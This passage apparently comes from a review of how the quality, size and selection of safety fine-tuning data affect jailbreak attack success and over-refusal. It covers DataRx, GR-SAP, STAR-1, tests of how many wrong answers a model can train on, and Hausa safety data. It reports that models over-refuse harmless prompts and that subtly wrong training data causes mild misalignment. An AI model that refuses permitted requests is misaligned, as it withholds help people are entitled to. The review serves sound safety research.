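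Zhang and colleagues give an example from their DataRx experiments on public safety datasets. Someone asks how to slip an insect into another person's food. The dataset's "safe" answer describes a friend who enjoys eating bugs and starts to explain the easiest way to serve him a new one. The model they were training had refused the same request, so this example would have taught it to be less careful.

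A larger safety set can also work less well than a smaller one, even when the data are good. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, Llama 3's harmful-response rate on WildJailbreak was about 23% without any safety data, 0.86% with 10% self-generated safety data, and 8.07% with 30%. The researchers suggest that a larger share brings in more noise. Another possible reason is that the larger set had a smaller proportion of hard cases. The recipe fills half of the safety data with hard cases until they run out, and they usually make up less than a tenth of what a model generates, so they may have run out before the share reached 30%.

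### Choosing the examples a model needs

In the DataRx experiments, Zhang and colleagues used even less safety data, about one example for every hundred task examples. Each model got only about 70 to 100 safety examples, so the choice of examples mattered a great deal.

Their method looks for examples where the dataset's answer is more of a refusal than the model's own answer. It first records the model's activations on 100 refusals and on 100 answers that comply with harmful requests, and averages each group. The refusal score of a prompt $x$ with an answer $y$ is then

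$$R(x,y) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big[\cos\big(h^l(x,y),\,C_r^l\big) - \cos\big(h^l(x,y),\,C_c^l\big)\Big]$$

where $h^l(x,y)$ holds the activations at layer $l$, $C_r^l$ and $C_c^l$ are the averages for refusals and compliance, and $L$ is the number of layers. The cosine is close to 1 when two sets of activations point in nearly the same direction. An example's value is $R$ for the dataset's answer minus $R$ for the model's own answer.

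For one high-ranking prompt, about how to deface Mount Rushmore, the dataset's answer is a refusal and scores 0.14. The model's own answer, which calls the question intriguing before warning that the act is illegal, scores −0.10. The difference, 0.24, is the example's score. For the insect question, the dataset's answer scores −0.11 and the model's refusal scores 0.16, so the example scores −0.27 and ranks near the bottom.

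Zhang and colleagues compared this method with several others on seven fine-tuning tasks. These are the average attack success rates.

| Safety examples added | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| BeaverTails, refusals only, balanced by topic | 27.9% | 22.7% | 71.7% |
| BeaverTails, chosen by DataRx | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |
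| AEGIS, random | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| AEGIS, refusals only, balanced by topic | 6.0% | 5.7% | 32.9% |
| AEGIS, chosen by DataRx | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |
| AEGIS, longest answers | 53.7% | 57.3% | 83.1% |

The biggest improvement on BeaverTails came from removing answers that weren't refusals. For Llama 3, this step and balancing the topics together cut the rate by 31 points, and choosing examples by what the model lacked cut it by another 14. On AEGIS, where random examples already helped, DataRx improved on the simpler filter by at most three points. Difficulty seems to matter less once the answers are sound, but DataRx also favours strong refusals, so the table doesn't completely separate the effect of difficulty from that of answer quality.

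A random sample of AEGIS also protected Llama 3 and Mistral better than the best selection from BeaverTails, so the choice of dataset can matter more than how examples are selected from it.

Using length to measure quality has worked well in general instruction tuning, but in the last row, choosing the longest answers turned a helpful dataset into a harmful one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that most of the refusal is in the first few words of an answer, so extra length adds little. The longest answers were probably also the ones that complied with the request.

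The exact figures are uncertain. The paper gives DataRx's result for Llama 3 with BeaverTails as 13.7% in one table and 17.2% in another, and it doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. It also reports that safer models generally over-refused more. Still, the differences between random BeaverTails and random AEGIS are so large that none of this is likely to reverse them.

### Should the answers sound like the model?

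The GR-SAP paper attributes part of its method's success to training each model on its own writing. Other results on self-written data are mixed. One method Zhang and colleagues tested has the model rewrite the dataset's answers in its own words. With BeaverTails, this lowered the attack success rate on Llama 3 from 59.2% to 21.5%. With AEGIS, it raised the rate from 7.5% to 12.2%, and the other two models also became less safe. Rewriting probably turns some bad answers into refusals but weakens some refusals that were already good.

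Random samples of GR-SAP's self-generated data, at the same 1% share, protected Qwen2.5 better than random AEGIS examples did, but protected Llama 3 and Mistral less well.

Including reasoning in the answers can also make a safety dataset better or worse, depending on which model trains on it. When Wang and colleagues deleted the reasoning from STAR-1's 1,000 examples, average safety after training fell from 90.3% to 54.1% for R1-1.5B and from 94.6% to 89.5% for R1-8B. But deleting it helped ordinary chat models. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct reached 97.7% without the reasoning and 91.4% with it.

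### How many wrong answers are too many?

If checking every answer is too expensive, a developer will want to know how many mistakes she can tolerate. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) tested this in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples about code, finance, health or law, with 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the answers correct. The errors were either obvious or subtle, except in the coding data, where they were all obvious.

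The paper contradicts itself about what happened when 10% to 25% of the answers were wrong. According to the abstract, the wrong answers badly damaged performance in the field but not moral alignment. The results section calls both effects insignificant, but the discussion describes a tenfold rise in dangerous and misaligned answers.

The results section best matches the paper's description of its graphs. In finance, health and law, performance climbed steeply as the share of correct answers rose from 10% to 25%, then levelled off. Moral alignment suffered noticeably only when more than 75% of the answers were wrong, and the coding data hardly affected it. The other passages may have confused 10% to 25% correct with 10% to 25% wrong.

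Even on this reading, the results aren't a good reason to tolerate errors. OpenAI's researchers found mild misalignment in the same model when only 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong. Ouyang and colleagues tested at temperature zero, so they could have missed bad behaviour that appears only sometimes. They also didn't fine-tune a model on entirely correct data. The "100% correct" point in their graphs is the original GPT-4o, so fine-tuning itself could have caused some of the losses.

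### When noisy data helps

Noise can also come from bad translation, which Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) studied in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*. They machine-translated 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF into Hausa, a West African language, and people edited 3,000 of the translations. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on either the edited examples alone or all 10,000. A judge rated the quality of the Hausa in the model's refusals. The last column shows these ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

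| Training | Data | Harmless prompts refused | Language quality of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.6% | 0.02 |
| SFT | 3,000 edited | 40.5% | 0.24 |
| SFT | 3,000 edited and 7,000 unedited | 24.5% | 0.35 |
| SFT, then DPO | 3,000 edited | 11.0% | 0.02 |
| SFT, then DPO | 3,000 edited and 7,000 unedited | 11.0% | 0.04 |

The unedited examples reduced over-refusal by 16 points and improved the model's Hausa when used for SFT, but made almost no difference when used for DPO. Machine translation had softened the harmful language in the rejected answers, and the researchers say that the unedited pairs each contained two safe answers, which left DPO with little contrast to learn from.

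These results concern fluency and over-refusal, not safety. Every version refused all 500 harmful prompts, including the untrained model, which wrote Hausa too poorly to give much harmful help. The experiment shows that adding noisy data to clean data can help. It doesn't show that a large noisy set beats a small clean one, because Lemofouet and colleagues didn't train a model on unedited examples alone.

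### What each experiment varied

These experiments are often cited for or against the same claim, but they tested different things.

| Comparison | Same number of examples? | Kinds of quality that differed |
|---|---|---|
| STAR-1: top-scoring or medium-scoring examples | Yes | Correctness, and possibly coverage |
| STAR-1: with or without reasoning | Yes | Closeness to the model's style |
| SafeChain: 1,000 or 40,000 examples | No | Little except coverage |
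| UnsafeChain: hard subset or full dataset | No | Difficulty and coverage |
| GR-SAP: public or self-generated data | Yes | All four |
| DataRx: selected or random examples | Yes | Correctness and difficulty |
| Ouyang and colleagues: share of wrong answers | Yes | Correctness |
| Hausa: edited data, with or without unedited data | No | Correctness of the translation |

None of these studies compares a small curated set with the larger collection it came from while keeping the amount of training the same. Wang and colleagues already have the data for such a test. They could train models on their sets of 40,961, 2,368 and 1,000 examples for the same number of updates, and measure over-refusal as well as safety.
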